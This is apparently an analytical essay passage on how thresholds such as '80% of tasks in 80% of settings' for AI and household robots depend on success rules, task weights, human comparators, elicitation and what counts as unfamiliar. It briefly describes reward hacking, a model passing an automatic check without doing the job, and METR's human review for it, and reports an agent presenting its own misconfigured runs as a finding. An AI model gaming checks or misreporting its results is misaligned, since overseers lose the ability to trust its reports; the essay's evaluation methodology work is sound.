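Automatic checks are easy to run and consistent, but they cover only what their designers thought to check. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none were useful to the staff. Yet Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned the label "borderline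 above the bar", so even within one exercise, meeting a threshold could depend on whether success means reaching the bar or producing something METR would use.

Company data suggest that the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work could be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the company figures as an adjusted 16 minutes and about nine minutes. The reliability level is the same on both sides, so it can't explain the difference, but the tasks, grading and extrapolation all differ, and Naam's comparison doesn't separate their effects.

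One objection Naam responds to concerns impossible tasks, which matter a great deal at a high reliability level. If one in four real assignments is impossible because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, no system can succeed on more than 75% of assignments, so no system has an 80% horizon. A system might still have a long 50% horizon.

### Help, limits and damage

A success rule must also specify how much human help the system may receive. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used one of two Claude models to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match the results that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. This is good evidence that Fable 5, the newer model, is more useful to a researcher, but it doesn't show whether either model could do the task alone.

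For a robot, the equivalent is a remote operator who takes over when it gets stuck. If the operator steps in on one chore in five, the owner may see every chore completed, while the robot completes 80% on its own. Both figures are useful, but only the 80% describes the robot's own ability. Wang Xingxing's "double 80%" allowed only voice commands, which seems to rule out a hidden operator, but he didn't say whether an owner could talk the robot through a mistake.

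Limits on time and money can also change a result. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. With no time limit, the gap is about seven points. A one-hour limit would probably widen it, since the older model averages more than an hour per task. Repeated tries also multiply the cost, so a rule that requires only one success in ten tries should specify who pays for the other nine tries.

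A robot can also do harm while finishing a chore, for example by scratching the floor as it loads the dishwasher. The k-tries formula applies to accidents as well as successes. If each try carries a 1% risk of serious damage, the risk of at least one such accident in ten tries is 9.6%. A lenient rule can therefore pass an unreliable robot while hiding how dangerous it was to reach the one success. The simplest remedy is to fail the whole case if any try causes serious damage.

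In software tasks, a model can pass the automatic check without doing the job, which is called a *reward hack*. METR uses both software and people to look for suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Without that step, a model could get credit for exploiting a flaw in the test.

### The human comparator

Many thresholds define success as matching a person, which leaves open *which* person. Suppose that on a legal drafting task, the median adult succeeds 5% of the time, a working lawyer 70% and a leading specialist 95%. A model at 60% is far better than the median adult but worse than the lawyer. Most adults can't do most specialised work at all, so a system could match the median adult on a long list of professional tasks while being useless to any employer. Comparing it with a skilled worker in each field sets a much higher bar, one that no single person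 could meet across all the fields. (The *Levels of AGI* paper states its comparators as percentiles of human performance.)

How long a task takes a person depends on their familiarity with the work as well as their skill. METR's testers are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish in much less time, so the same model would have a shorter horizon if METR timed people with that knowledge.

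People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed 50% or 80% success rate may not be the right standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. On that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months on the 50% measure over the same period. But the length of the horizon depends heavily on how good the people are. A comment in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* cites a check that assumes well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks. Under that assumption, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is just 35.9 minutes.

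Even at a fixed reliability level, a model's time horizon depends on human performance, because tasks are scaled by how long they take people. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR also averages only successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is reassuring for forecasts of the pace of progress. But a threshold depends on the length of the horizon, and at one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of crossing by more than four months.

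### Elicitation

*Elicitation* is the work a tester does to get a system to show its full ability. It includes choosing the instructions, giving the system suitable tools and sometimes training it further. A genuine success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do so with that set-up, which the tester may have chosen poorly.

In its test, Epoch had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. With that budget, a model that got every completed run right would have scored 78% and missed an 80% bar because of Astra's mistake.

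METR tries to catch such problems before the main test. It first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a *scaffold* (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work) and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The separation matters because a tester who adjusted the set-up on the test tasks could tailor it to them and overstate what the model can do elsewhere. After the runs, METR checks again whether the token budget was large enough.

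No amount of effort proves that a better set-up doesn't exist. This is a serious problem when the score triggers safeguards, because the developer running the test may prefer a low score, while an attacker has a strong incentive to keep improving the tools. Publishing the score after each round of elicitation helps. If a model's score rises from 60% to 72% and then to 79%, the developer has little basis for saying that the model can't reach 80%. If the score is only 61% after three further rounds of serious work, the claim is much easier to believe.

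## The population of tasks and its weights

A claim such as "80% of tasks" depends on a list of tasks, a rule for where one task ends and the next begins, and a weight for each task. A different choice for any of these can put a system above 80% without changing what it can do.

### Splitting one chore into six

Suppose a household robot can do seven out of ten chores, including the laundry, so it scores 70%. If the manufacturer replaces "do the laundry" with six steps (collect the clothes, sort them, load the machine, start it, move the clothes to the dryer and fold them), the list grows to 15 tasks. The robot can do 12 of them, so it now scores 80%. Splitting the laundry into 21 steps would raise the score to 90%. A competitor could split a chore the robot can't do into six steps that it also can't do, which would lower the original score to 7 out of 15, or 47%.

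A longer list is sometimes justified. Suppose the robot fails at cooking dinner only because it can't use a sharp knife. Listing dinner as six steps, five of which it can do, also gives 12 out of 15. The longer list then includes a real ability that the shorter one missed, though the robot still can't cook dinner. One reasonable test is whether anybody would want the step done on its own. A cook may be glad of a robot that washes the vegetables and boils the water, but few people would want one that only sorts their laundry.

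A simple safeguard is to split the weight along with the task. If the laundry counts for a tenth of the total, each of its six steps counts for a sixtieth, and the robot stays at 70% however finely anyone divides the laundry. But a partly finished chore earns partial credit, so the five dinner steps would raise the score to 78%. Weighting by hours has the same effect, because the hours spent on the steps add up to the hours spent on the chore.

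### Count, frequency, hours and value

The next table uses the robot's original results and changes only the weights. All the numbers are invented, and the last column shows what the family would pay someone else to do the work.

| | Number of chores | Times a week | Hours a week | Weekly cost of hiring someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven chores the robot can do | 7 | 85 | 15 | $300 |
| Cooking dinner | 1 | 7 | 7 | $210 |
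| Helping a grandparent wash | 1 | 7 | 2 | $80 |
| Household repairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | $60 |
| Share the robot can do | 70% | 85% | 60% | 46% |

The robot passes an 80% threshold when tasks are weighted by frequency but fails it on the other three measures. Someone worn down by constant small interruptions might reasonably choose frequency, while a person who wants free evenings would choose hours. Cooking takes up more than a quarter of those hours.

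Cost is the natural weight for claims about the economy, such as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", but it mixes wages into a measure of ability. If cooks' wages doubled, the robot's score would fall from 46% to 35% even though the robot had not changed. Cost also gives no weight to unpaid care and housework unless someone invents a price for them, which is awkward when measuring a household robot.

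### O*NET and the size of a task

Most studies of AI and paid work take their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It describes occupations with roughly 19,000 short task statements, and surveyed workers rate how relevant, important and frequent each task is. AI systems have no O*NET score because the database only lists tasks and doesn't test performance on them.

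O*NET covers occupations, so it has no entries for a family's own housework. It also has gaps within paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) matched O*NET to US wage data and found 47 catch-all categories, such as "Surgeons, All Other", with no task statements.

The statements also differ in scope. For travel agents, collecting payment is one task, and planning, arranging and selling whole tours is another. A plain count gives the two equal weight. The workers' ratings help, but they aren't proportional to the amount of work. The frequency scale runs from 1, for yearly or less, to 7, for hourly or more. Using that score as a weight gives an hourly task only seven times the weight of a yearly one, although a full-time worker does the hourly task about 2,000 times as often.

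### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI used O*NET to build GDPval, a test of AI models on office and other computer-based work. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighting each task by the average of its three O*NET ratings. The list of occupations therefore depends on its own share-of-tasks threshold. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations, based on their own work. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

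GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, a lot of unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. Its 220 public tasks cover 71% of the skills in O*NET and 63% of the work activities, but only 14% of the individual tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. OpenAI used GDP and wages only to choose the occupations, not to weight the results. Each occupation contributes the same number of tasks, however many people work in it.

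Reweighting GDPval by hours would require settling how long the tasks take. Patwardhan and colleagues give a median of 5 hours for the public tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the same tasks, based on separate annotations from the data company Snorkel AI. It also adds 83 tasks from 36 further occupations, which have a median of 4 hours and aren't weighted by GDP either.

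To score GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the top score in February 2026 as 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on GDPval tasks, but it ranks models against each other instead of against people, so its results can't be used to update that percentage.

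The Remote Labor Index mostly uses work that people had already done for clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and found 43 suitable for testing. They bought samples of past work from freelancers, added some projects from elsewhere, and after several rounds of checks kept 240 projects, which cover 23 of Upwork's categories.

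The index excludes physical work, team projects and work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring. It also excludes anything that judges can't easily assess in a web browser, such as the server side of a website. Much of what remains is design, 3D modelling, video and audio. A system succeeds if its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

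When the index launched in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By about mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise probably comes from a better set-up, in which the newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts.

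#### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. In both tests, human judges compare the model's work with a professional's, so differences in how the tests define success explain little of the gap.

Project length is a poor explanation for the low scores on freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours, while the average GDPval task takes a professional about seven, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates within the index rise slightly as projects get longer. On GDPval, success rates fall as tasks get longer, so length may matter for office work.

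Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index's are mostly multimedia, where models are weaker. To design a ring, for example, a model has to operate 3D software and notice when the result looks wrong. This difference comes largely from what each team left out. The index includes only work that judges can see or hear, which excludes much of the programming that models do well. GDPval leaves out most of the work of finding context, because its instructions supply nearly all of it. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

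GPT-5.2 could score anywhere between 2.5% and 71% on a list that combined the two kinds of task, depending on their proportions. It would reach 50%, and so be able to do "most" of the list, once tasks like GDPval's made up about 70% of it. Whether 70% is the right proportion depends on what the share is meant to describe, not on the model, and neither test contains a representative sample of all digital work.

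Weighting the same list of tasks differently can reverse a ranking. At launch, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. GPT-5 led when projects were weighted by price, with $1,180 of work against Grok 4's $858, out of about $144,000. The index has 240 projects, so Grok 4 had five successes and GPT-5 had four, and the reversal is weak evidence of which model was better. The result for Manus, the leading system, is more informative. It completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the total value, because its successes were mostly on cheaper projects.

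### Shares of tasks across shares of occupations

Some well-known statistics about AI and jobs have the form "X% of tasks in Y% of settings", with occupations as the settings. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023) estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed to language models, and about 19% were in occupations with at least 50% exposed. Both are settings-first statements, with each occupation weighted by its number of workers.

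"Exposed" meant that a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for the task without lowering the quality. A person might still do half the work on every exposed task, so a fully exposed occupation could still need all its skills. The estimates also relied heavily on software that did not yet exist. About 15% of tasks qualified with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% with additional software. The study was a forecast of where AI might help, made when GPT-4 was new, and its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

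The Anthropic Economic Index measures use instead. It matches samples of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and counts how many of each occupation's tasks appear. In the first report, in February 2025, Anthropic found that about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% for at least three quarters. For the one-quarter threshold, Anthropic reported 49% in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and about 49% in March (Anthropic, 2026).

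These percentages can't be compared with those in *GPTs are GPTs*, because here each occupation counts equally, regardless of how many workers it has. The figure that rose to 49% also cannot fall, because Anthropic combined tasks from all its reports so far, and a task that has appeared once stays on the list even if people stop using Claude for it.

An occupation's place in such a ranking changes a great deal once tasks have weights. Anthropic calculated what it calls *effective AI coverage*:

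effective coverage = sum over tasks of (share of working time × Claude's success rate).

O*NET lists nine tasks for data entry workers, and people had used Claude for only two of them (22%). But one of the two, reading and entering data from source documents, fills most of the working day. If that task took 80% of working time and Claude succeeded at it in 90% of attempts (figures chosen only for illustration), it alone would give 72% coverage. Data entry has one of the highest effective coverages of any occupation. Weighting by time lowers coverage for microbiologists, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the ones that take the most time, which involve hands-on work with laboratory equipment.

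Effective coverage is closer to a measure of ability than a count of tasks is, but it isn't a test, because success is rated by Claude from its own transcripts and users choose which tasks to bring to it. If users avoid tasks on which they expect Claude to fail, its success rate is higher than it would be on the whole job. But a task may also be missing from the transcripts because nobody has tried it, or because workers use another company's model for it.

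A survey of Claude users gives some idea of how far AI use can differ from AI ability. Anthropic launched the survey in April 2026 and asked users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. On average, respondents gave a higher share than the observed use for their occupation, but a lower one than a common measure of what language models could do in theory. The respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so their answers don't represent the workforce. The order still makes sense, because some tasks that AI could do never appear in the records, and the theoretical measure includes tasks that AI can help with but can't do alone.

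### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

All readings of a joint threshold should be equivalent at 100%. If a machine can do every task in every occupation, every entry in the table is a "yes", so neither the weights nor the order of the percentages matters. Yet experts' forecasts differ by decades depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations.

The evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do any of them better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption.

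| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations are fully automatable | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the 50% dates is hard to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Deciding what to do next and fitting the pieces together don't make a job more than its tasks, because they are also tasks, and "every task" ought to include them.

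More likely, the two phrases bring different lists to mind. "Every task" may suggest short, separate pieces of work like those in a benchmark. "All occupations" suggests whole careers, and the survey encouraged this by first asking that group about particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest job probably led them to forecast a later date. The survey is therefore good evidence that wording affects forecasts but weak evidence about when either event will happen.

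Forecast dates were already moving earlier before this survey. Compared with the 2022 edition, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Forecasts have shortened much further since, and by late 2026 some prominent forecasters expected AI to surpass top experts at nearly every task before 2030. More than a third of the ordinary users who responded to the Anthropic survey thought AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. None of this shows whether the wording gap has closed, because measuring it requires putting both questions to comparable groups.

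### Frozen and moving task lists

Work changes as AI improves, so a threshold also needs a date for its task list. Suppose clients pay for 100 hours of work, and an AI system can do 40 of them. The clients then start using the AI themselves for 30 of those 40 hours and stop paying for them, while 10 hours of new work appear that the AI can't do. The system still scores 40% on the old list, but it can do only 10 of the 80 hours on the new one, or 12.5%.

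Value weights can produce the same effect without any task disappearing. If the household robot cut the cost of its seven chores from $300 a week to $30, those chores would fall from 46% to 8% of the family's costs at the new prices, and the robot's score would drop even though it had become more useful.

Freelance markets show signs of such changes. The data company Vollna studied more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer postings in 11 of 12 main categories, including falls of 32% in writing and 20% in translation, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. AI may not explain the overall decline, but if clients had started using AI for simple work, we would expect that work to fall more than the rest.

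New work is also appearing. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, though average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, reported new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects. A task list drawn from Upwork in 2026 would therefore contain less routine writing than one drawn in 2024, and current models would probably score lower on it.

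#### The case for a frozen list

A frozen list makes scores comparable over time. If a system's score rises from 60% to 80% on identical tasks under identical conditions, it has improved at those tasks. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) uses a fixed set of projects to calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing the whole set, much as a price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. A frozen list also suits contracts and bets, because neither side can win by arguing about which tasks still count as work.

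Frozen task lists become outdated, though. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks are set on a date that has already passed. One is to write an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier after the events. Two other tasks rely on web pages that no longer work. Developers can also train models for the tasks on a list once it is public, so Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private.

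The more serious objection to a fixed list of tasks is that a system can pass it without putting people out of work. A list of common tasks from 1900 would include hauling water, harvesting by hand and setting type. Machines can now do most of that work, yet billions of people have jobs because people moved on to tasks that machines couldn't do.

#### The case for a moving list

To find out whether employers still need people, one has to look at the work employers currently pay for. A moving list also tests whether a system can cope with new kinds of work, which matters more for general intelligence than mastering an old set. Its drawback is that tasks drop off the list when AI succeeds at them. If people keep shifting to whatever AI does badly, the share could stay below 80% indefinitely even as AI takes over one kind of work after another.

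Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to think that scores on the two kinds of list might eventually agree. A calculator could do the sums of the human calculators it replaced, but it couldn't do their next jobs. An AI system that could do all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for it, would probably have general skills that carry over to new jobs. If so, a score near 100% on a frozen list would predict a high score on the next list.

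The argument is plausible at 100% but much weaker at 80%. The missing 20% might include the abilities that new jobs demand, such as dealing with clients or working in a team, neither of which the Remote Labor Index tests.

Statisticians who measure consumer prices combine the two approaches. They fix a basket of goods for a period, replace it as spending changes, and price both baskets at the time of the switch so that they can join the two series. AI testers could do the same with tasks. If a system scored 82% on the 2026 list and 71% on the 2027 list in the same week, the 11-point difference would come from the change of list, and a later rise from 71% would reflect better performance. A contract with an 80% threshold would still have to specify the list, since this system would pass on the 2026 list and fail on the 2027 list.

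## The population of settings and the meaning of unfamiliar

An 80/80 threshold needs a list of homes as well as a list of chores. Someone has to decide what counts as one home, which homes belong on the list and how much weight each carries. Wang Xingxing's version also requires the homes to be unfamiliar, and that word can mean at least five things.

### Which homes count, and for how much

Suppose a robot works in six homes out of ten, or 60%. Its maker then rearranges the furniture twice in each of those six homes, and the robot still works every time. If every arrangement counts as a separate setting, the robot now works in 18 settings out of 22, or 82%. The score stays at 60% if each home keeps the same total weight, however many arrangements the maker tries.

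Researchers differ widely on what counts as a separate setting. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways of controlling a robot arm across "layouts", meaning arrangements of objects on a table. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at seven universities in which people often left the robot where it was and changed the lighting, camera angle, tablecloth and objects. These are sensible ways to vary a test, but changing a tablecloth is a much smaller change than moving to a new home. Even within one home, the kitchen and the bedroom could count as one setting or two. A robot that works in every kitchen but no bedroom works in half of those rooms, but in no homes if it has to work in both rooms for a home to count.

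A tester can enter only the homes of people who agree, and those homes may well be tidier than the homes of people who refuse. A robot's maker can also exclude homes deliberately. If a fifth of homes have stairs, and a wheeled robot fails in all of them but passes in 80% of the rest, it passes in 64% of all homes, but its maker can reach 80% by excluding the homes with stairs.

The mix of homes matters too. Suppose a robot passes in 90% of flats and 50% of cluttered houses. If flats make up a share f of the homes, the share in which it passes is

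0.9f + 0.5(1 − f) = 0.5 + 0.4f.

The robot meets the 80% bar only if flats make up at least three quarters of the homes (f ≥ 0.75). It would pass in a city of tower blocks and fail in most suburbs.

Even when exactly three quarters of homes are flats, the result depends on what the percentage counts. The assumptions below are invented.

| What counts equally | Assumption | Weight on flats | Share that passes |
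|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | three flats for every house | 75% | 80% |
| People | two people in each flat, four in each house | 60% | 74% |
| Hours of use | owners of houses run the robot three times as long | 50% | 70% |
| Robots sold | nine buyers in ten live in flats | 90% | 86% |

Counting people makes sense for a claim about how many lives the robot could improve. Sales are the easiest figure for a manufacturer to collect, but they overstate the share of homes where the robot works, because people are more likely to buy one if it suits their home. Returns increase the overstatement. If 80 of 100 robots sold work well and half of the 20 disappointed owners return theirs, the robot works in 80 of the remaining 90 homes, so its success rate rises from 80% to 89% even though the robot hasn't improved.

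### Five senses of unfamiliar

| What is new | Example | What the robot may already know |
|---|---|---|
| The objects | a teapot of a shape it has never handled | the kitchen, and other teapots |
| The layout | the plates have moved to another cupboard | the plates, the cupboards and the room |
| The building | a flat it has never entered | the same model of dishwasher, or an identical flat next door |
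| The country | low tables, floor mattresses and unfamiliar appliances | cups, towels and doors |
| The place, as far as training goes | the developer collected no data there | almost everything, if similar places were in the data |

If a robot trains in a hundred rooms of one hotel chain and is then tested in a room in another of the chain's buildings, the building is new to it but almost nothing else is. A robot that has spent a year in its owner's kitchen may still fail when the owner buys an air fryer. The Next Web reports that Wang's November 2025 target ruled out any training specific to the scene. That rule excludes practice in the test home but still allows it in near-identical homes.

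The experiments in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) allow a rough comparison between new objects and new rooms. Researchers taught a robot arm to pour from a bottle into a mug (with the bottle's cap on) and to place a computer mouse on a mat. They trained versions of the robot on different numbers of objects, rooms or object-room pairs, then tested each version in conditions that were not in its training. The percentages below are converted from the raw scores, which give partial credit.

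| What was new in the test | Pouring, 8 in training | Pouring, 32 in training | Mouse, 8 in training | Mouse, 32 in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 81% | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Room | 69% | 96% | 60% | 87% |
| Both | 63% | 88% | 56% | 92% |

With only eight examples in training, a new room hurt performance more than new objects did, and a new room with new objects hurt it most. With 32 examples, the gaps were much smaller and no longer followed a consistent order. The researchers ran the three kinds of test in separate batches, with different starting positions, so small differences between rows mean little.

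A robot trained to pour in a single room scored just 14% in new rooms, the kind of steep drop that Wang described. Training in more rooms largely repaired it, but further gains may require much more training data. The researchers extrapolated their curve and predicted that scoring 99% on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs of rooms and objects, about 37 times as many as they used.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, measured how unfamiliar buildings affect a robot's performance. Their model, from the American company Physical Intelligence, controls a wheeled robot with two arms. They trained versions with data from between 3 and 104 locations, holding the amount of data constant, and tested them on four chores in mock homes. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained with data from 104 other locations did about as well as a control version trained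 on data from the test homes.

Unfamiliarity had therefore almost stopped mattering for these chores. This doesn't mean the robot was good at them, because a robot can do equally badly in familiar and unfamiliar homes. The comparison is still useful for a threshold about unfamiliar homes because it separates failures caused by the new home from failures the robot would have made anywhere.

Test objects can also differ in how new they are. In a separate experiment, Black and colleagues asked the robot to pick out one item from several, using either new examples of kinds of object it had seen in training or kinds it had not, such as a funnel and safety goggles. Success rose with the number of training locations in both cases, but faster for the familiar kinds. A report that a robot handled "new objects" could describe either result.

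### Mapping walks, corrections and practice

Suppose a robot can do 12 of 20 chores (60%) when it arrives in a new home. Its owner leads it through the rooms for ten minutes so it can build a map, and it can then do 15 (75%). After the owner corrects it five times that same afternoon ("the pans go in the lower drawer"), it can do 17 (85%). It crosses the 80% bar for that home only after the corrections.

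A ban on training in the home doesn't clearly exclude either step. The map needn't change the model, and the robot might store each correction as a line of text. Forbidding this help would also be odd, since a new human cleaner usually gets a tour and asks where things go. But an owner who has to give instructions for every chore is making many of the decisions the robot should make. The clearest solution is to publish separate scores for the robot on arrival, after a tour of a stated length, and after a stated number of corrections.

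According to *π0.7* (2026), a robot running Physical Intelligence's later model would fail if simply asked to do something as long and unfamiliar as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. A person could talk it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The company then trained a second model on recordings of such coaching to give the instructions instead. With this second model, the robot roughly matched its performance with a live coach on five tasks, although nobody had ever steered its arms through them.

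It is debatable whether cooking the sweet potato still counts as an unfamiliar task. Similar appliances had also appeared in human videos and outside datasets used in training. The paper acknowledges that its training data is so broad that it is hard to measure how new an instruction is, and this will get harder as developers collect more data. An outsider who can't search the data has to take the developer's word that a task or a home is new.

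General-purpose language models raise the same problem in another form, because they can learn from examples in their instructions without further training. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model saw a correct demonstration of the task, recorded in a different layout. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to control the robot on some of the simulated household tasks in a competition. Each attempt began from a saved copy of a session in which Astra had already practised on training versions of the task. A rule against training, in the usual sense of adjusting the model's internal numbers, would allow both.

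### What tests in new places have found

To support an 80/80 claim, a test would need to use a representative list of chores and a varied set of homes, test one robot on enough combinations of the two, and count completed chores. Published tests do some of this, but none does all of it.

#### Real rooms

Black and colleagues tested their robot in three real homes that were absent from its training data. They ran ten trials each of putting dishes in the sink, an item in a drawer and laundry in a basket. They report that the robot succeeded consistently, but their percentages measure progress on each chore, so a robot that moves half the dishes scores about 50%, and one that does everything except close the drawer scores 75%.

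With three chores and three homes, the robot would have to manage every chore in every home to meet an 80/80 threshold, because two out of three is only 67%. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about household chores in general, because all three chores involve putting things away and all three were in the training data. According to the paper, the robot had persistent trouble in some homes because they had unfamiliar drawer handles or cabinets that were physically hard to open, so failures may cluster in particular homes instead of spreading evenly.

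*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* includes a complete table of success rates for four tasks in the same eight new places, which is rarer. Each rate is based on five attempts with new objects.

| | Pour water | Place mouse | Fold towel | Unplug charger | Tasks at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 4 of 4 |
| Place 2 | 40% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 2 of 4 |
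| Place 3 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 3 of 4 |
| Place 4 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Place 5 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Place 6 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 3 of 4 |
| Place 7 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Place 8 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Places at 80% or more | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | |

The pooled success rate is 89%, but if a task counts as done when at least four of the five attempts succeed, the results fail an 80/80 threshold in both orders. At least 80% of the tasks are done in only five of the eight places (63%), and only three of the four tasks (75%) are done in at least 80% of the places. This is largely because there are so few tasks, so a place can score 75% or 100% but nothing in between. The same results would pass a threshold of 75% of tasks in 75% of places in both orders.

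One more successful towel fold in Place 3 would also have been enough for an 80/80 pass on the tasks-first reading. The researchers trained a separate model for each task and wheeled the arm into each room on a table, so the results don't describe one robot that can do all four tasks. They are good evidence that single skills can carry over to new rooms, which is necessary for Wang's milestone but far from sufficient.

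RoboArena has far more variety. Atreya and colleagues let testers at universities in the United States, Canada and South Korea choose their own scenes and tasks for a robot arm. In each comparison, a tester ran two control models on the same task without knowing which was which, then judged which did better. Testers made 612 comparisons and also ran the other five models on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts across dozens of scenes and hundreds of instructions.

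The main result is a ranking of the seven models, which was more accurate than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. A ranking can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The testers also recorded progress scores, but these depend on which tasks they chose. Testers can choose harder tasks as robots improve, which Atreya and colleagues count as an advantage. For a threshold it is a drawback, because a robot could improve and keep getting the same score.

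The models performed fairly well when lighting, viewpoint and background changed. They performed worse with tools, cloth and multi-step instructions. If that pattern holds in homes, the share of tasks may be harder to raise than the share of settings, at least when settings differ mainly in appearance.

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions in a row, and the model clearly beat the company's earlier ones. The success rate is the share of instructions followed correctly, so a robot that followed five out of six in every scenario would score 83% without completing any scenario. The result shows progress in following instructions in new rooms, but it can't be converted into a share of chores.

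#### Simulated homes

Trying many tasks is much cheaper in simulation. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) defines 1,000 everyday household activities for a simulated robot, and an annual challenge tests a selection of them. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the first edition had 50 tasks, each attempted ten times from randomised starting conditions. The 2026 edition had 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal.

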